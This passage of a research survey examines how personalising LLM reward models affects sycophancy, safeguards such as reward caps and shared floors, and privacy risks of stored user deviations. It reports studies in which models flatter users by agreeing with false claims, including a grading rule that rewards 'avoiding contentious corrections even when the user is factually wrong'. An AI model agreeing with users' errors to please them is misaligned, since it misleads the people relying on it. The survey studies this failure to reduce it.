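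With no history, the rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. A memory profile distilled from a participant's chats was associated with an increase of 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five. The raw conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, of 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information itself.

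Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate warranted from unwarranted agreement in a larger study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users and labeled each user's claim in advance, for example as false or contested, so that a grader could tell whether a response should have challenged it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect, so the increase came from matching the profile to the user. But a long conversation with personal content raised the rate by about two points even when the conversation was another user's.

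Plain factual questions may be less affected. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that, for eight of nine models, personalisation did not significantly change how often the model agreed with a user's stated wrong answer on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Personalisation can still reduce accuracy when the user has not stated a wrong answer. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025), adding the user's preferences to the prompt made Llama 3 70B fail on 5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and smaller models such as Mistral 7B failed on a quarter or more.

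All these experiments put user information in a prompt. A deviation fitted to comparisons would learn a preference for agreement from people's choices, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference of this kind. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the chosen response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In Community Alignment, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. For false moral claims, however, people on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How well a baseline guards against flattery therefore depends on the data used to build it.

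### Caps, floors and named attributes

Three safeguards would each change the outcome in the antibiotics example. The last row assumes that 0.3 of the agreement's deviation comes from its warm tone and 2.2 from the fact that it agrees:

| Rule | Correction | Agreement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full personal reward, λ = 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Agreement |
| Contrast weight capped at 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.65 | Correction |
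| Shared floor: baseline score of at least 0 | 1.7 | Excluded | Correction |
| Personalise tone only | 1.7 | −0.3 | Correction |

Capping the product λδ limits how far a user's taste can override the baseline. If λδ can't exceed c in either direction, one response can gain at most 2c on another, so no user's taste can overturn a baseline lead greater than 2c. Capping λ alone doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough deviation δ can still outweigh the baseline. LoRe's weighted averages have a different limit built in. If every shared reward function scores the correction higher, every user's score does too. RBD has no such limit because its weights can be negative. In tests with a single shared direction, Eldagla and colleagues found that 13 of 1,000 fits gave a user a negative total weight, which reversed all of the population's rankings for that user.

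An experiment on factual errors suggests that the right limit depends on the question. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, combined 500 factual questions with 500 that require the user's history. They trained a detector to recognise when personal information was distorting the model's internal state. One remedy removed the personal shift entirely when the detector fired, which is like setting λ to 0 for that question. A softer one nudged the state towards factual answers or personal ones, depending on the detector's estimate. With DPL, the method that describes how a user differs from others, and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, accuracy was:

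| Treatment | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPL alone | 37.2% | 12.0% |
| Soft nudge | 36.4% | 17.6% |
| Complete removal when the detector fires | 28.3% | 75.1% |
| Soft nudge, with removal in high-risk cases | 36.8% | 78.4% |

The benchmark is designed to expose this failure, so 12% is not a typical accuracy. The soft nudge also only approximates a smaller λ, because it moves every user's state along the same average direction. Even so, the results suggest that switching personalisation off for some questions works better than turning it down slightly for all of them. *PersonaDual* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a model to select when to use personal information.

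A shared floor discards unacceptable answers before the personal reward ranks the rest, so a user's deviation from the baseline can't bring a discarded answer back. Separate tests of accuracy and harm would make a better floor than the baseline score, which also reflects popularity. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows how to learn a floor from comparisons by treating behaviour as unsafe if all users reject it. The method is for agents that choose actions, not chatbots, and its main analysis assumes that unsafe actions carry a very large penalty for every user.

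Barreto and colleagues point out that best-of-N already partly maintains a minimum standard, because the reward can only choose among answers that the language model generates. This protection weakens as N grows. If 1% of drafts are harmful, the chance of at least one harmful draft is 15% with 16 drafts and 47% with 64, and a user's reward may favour a harmful one.

Personalising only named attributes, such as length or tone, can still reward agreement at the expense of accuracy, even when accuracy is not on the list. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. The rule for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on these rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for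 models trained on the opposite rules. For supportiveness alone, the gap was six percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had effects in both directions.

The attributes also have to measure what their names suggest. Eldagla and colleagues defined six concepts by having a language model write contrasting texts, then repeated the process with another model. The two resulting directions for formatting were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, but those for repetition were partly opposed, at −0.25. Formatting is therefore safer to personalise than an attribute such as repetition, whose meaning depends on the model that defines it.

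### Whose standards the floor enforces

A fixed standard can also impose the majority's taste on everyone else. Pooled training amounts to majority voting, so a baseline may penalise an unpopular but harmless preference, and a tight cap then stops the user from correcting it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that safety standards contain unacknowledged value judgements and are typically "static and monocultural", because they assume a consensus about harm that does not exist. Any rule that kept scores close to the pooled baseline would work badly for the PersonalLLM user whose choices the pooled model predicted only 35% of the time.

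One reply is to limit the floor to factual errors and serious harm and leave taste to the deviation. The grading scheme of Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows one way to draw the line. It gives contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and private experiences their own categories, so a grader does not have to call them true or false. People will still disagree about which category a claim belongs in.

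Another reply is to base the floor on what every group rejects instead of what most people reject. This protects minorities from the majority's taste, but requiring literal unanimity would be fragile. If each of 100 annotators has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous answer by mistake, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A workable rule would have to tolerate some error without ignoring small groups.

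Some users may also need more protection than the shared standards provide. *SafeCRS* (2026) objects that standard safety methods define harm for the whole population and miss individual sensitivities, such as a need to avoid horror films. Letting users add restrictions but not remove the shared ones would meet this objection without weakening anyone's protection. It would not help users who think a shared restriction is unfair, because they would need some say in setting the shared restrictions.

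### What a stored deviation can reveal

A deviation that predicts someone's choices contains information about that person. RBD's deviations on PRISM and Community Alignment did not improve its predictions, so storing them would reveal little. For simulated users, however, about half of its fitted directions identified the right person.

Recommender systems are the closest comparison, since many also store a list of numbers for each user. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work in which such lists leaked private attributes. The preferences behind the lists can also reveal personal traits. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one study that predicted traits including age, gender and personality from Facebook likes with 85% to 95% accuracy. A few weights for brevity and formality should reveal less than a long record of likes, though weights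 for political or religious content could be just as sensitive.

Private adapters also risk revealing which texts a developer trained them on. In *LoRA-Leak* (2025), an attack could rank a random training text above a random text from outside the training data 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Access to the original model increased the risk. Contrastive methods such as CoPe keep both the original model and the adapted one, so anyone who obtained both could make the same comparison.

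Keeping the stored numbers secret is not enough to protect a user's privacy. Li, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) that outsiders can infer much of what a personalised agent retains about its user from the agent's visible choices alone.

Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result, offers more formal protection. But the mechanisms for preference data listed in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) protect only one comparison or its label, and a person usually supplies many comparisons. In the simplest form of the guarantee, the limits multiply, so if one comparison can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, 20 comparisons from the same person can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000. Protecting all of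 a person's comparisons together requires much more noise, which would also obscure the small differences that a personal deviation is meant to capture.
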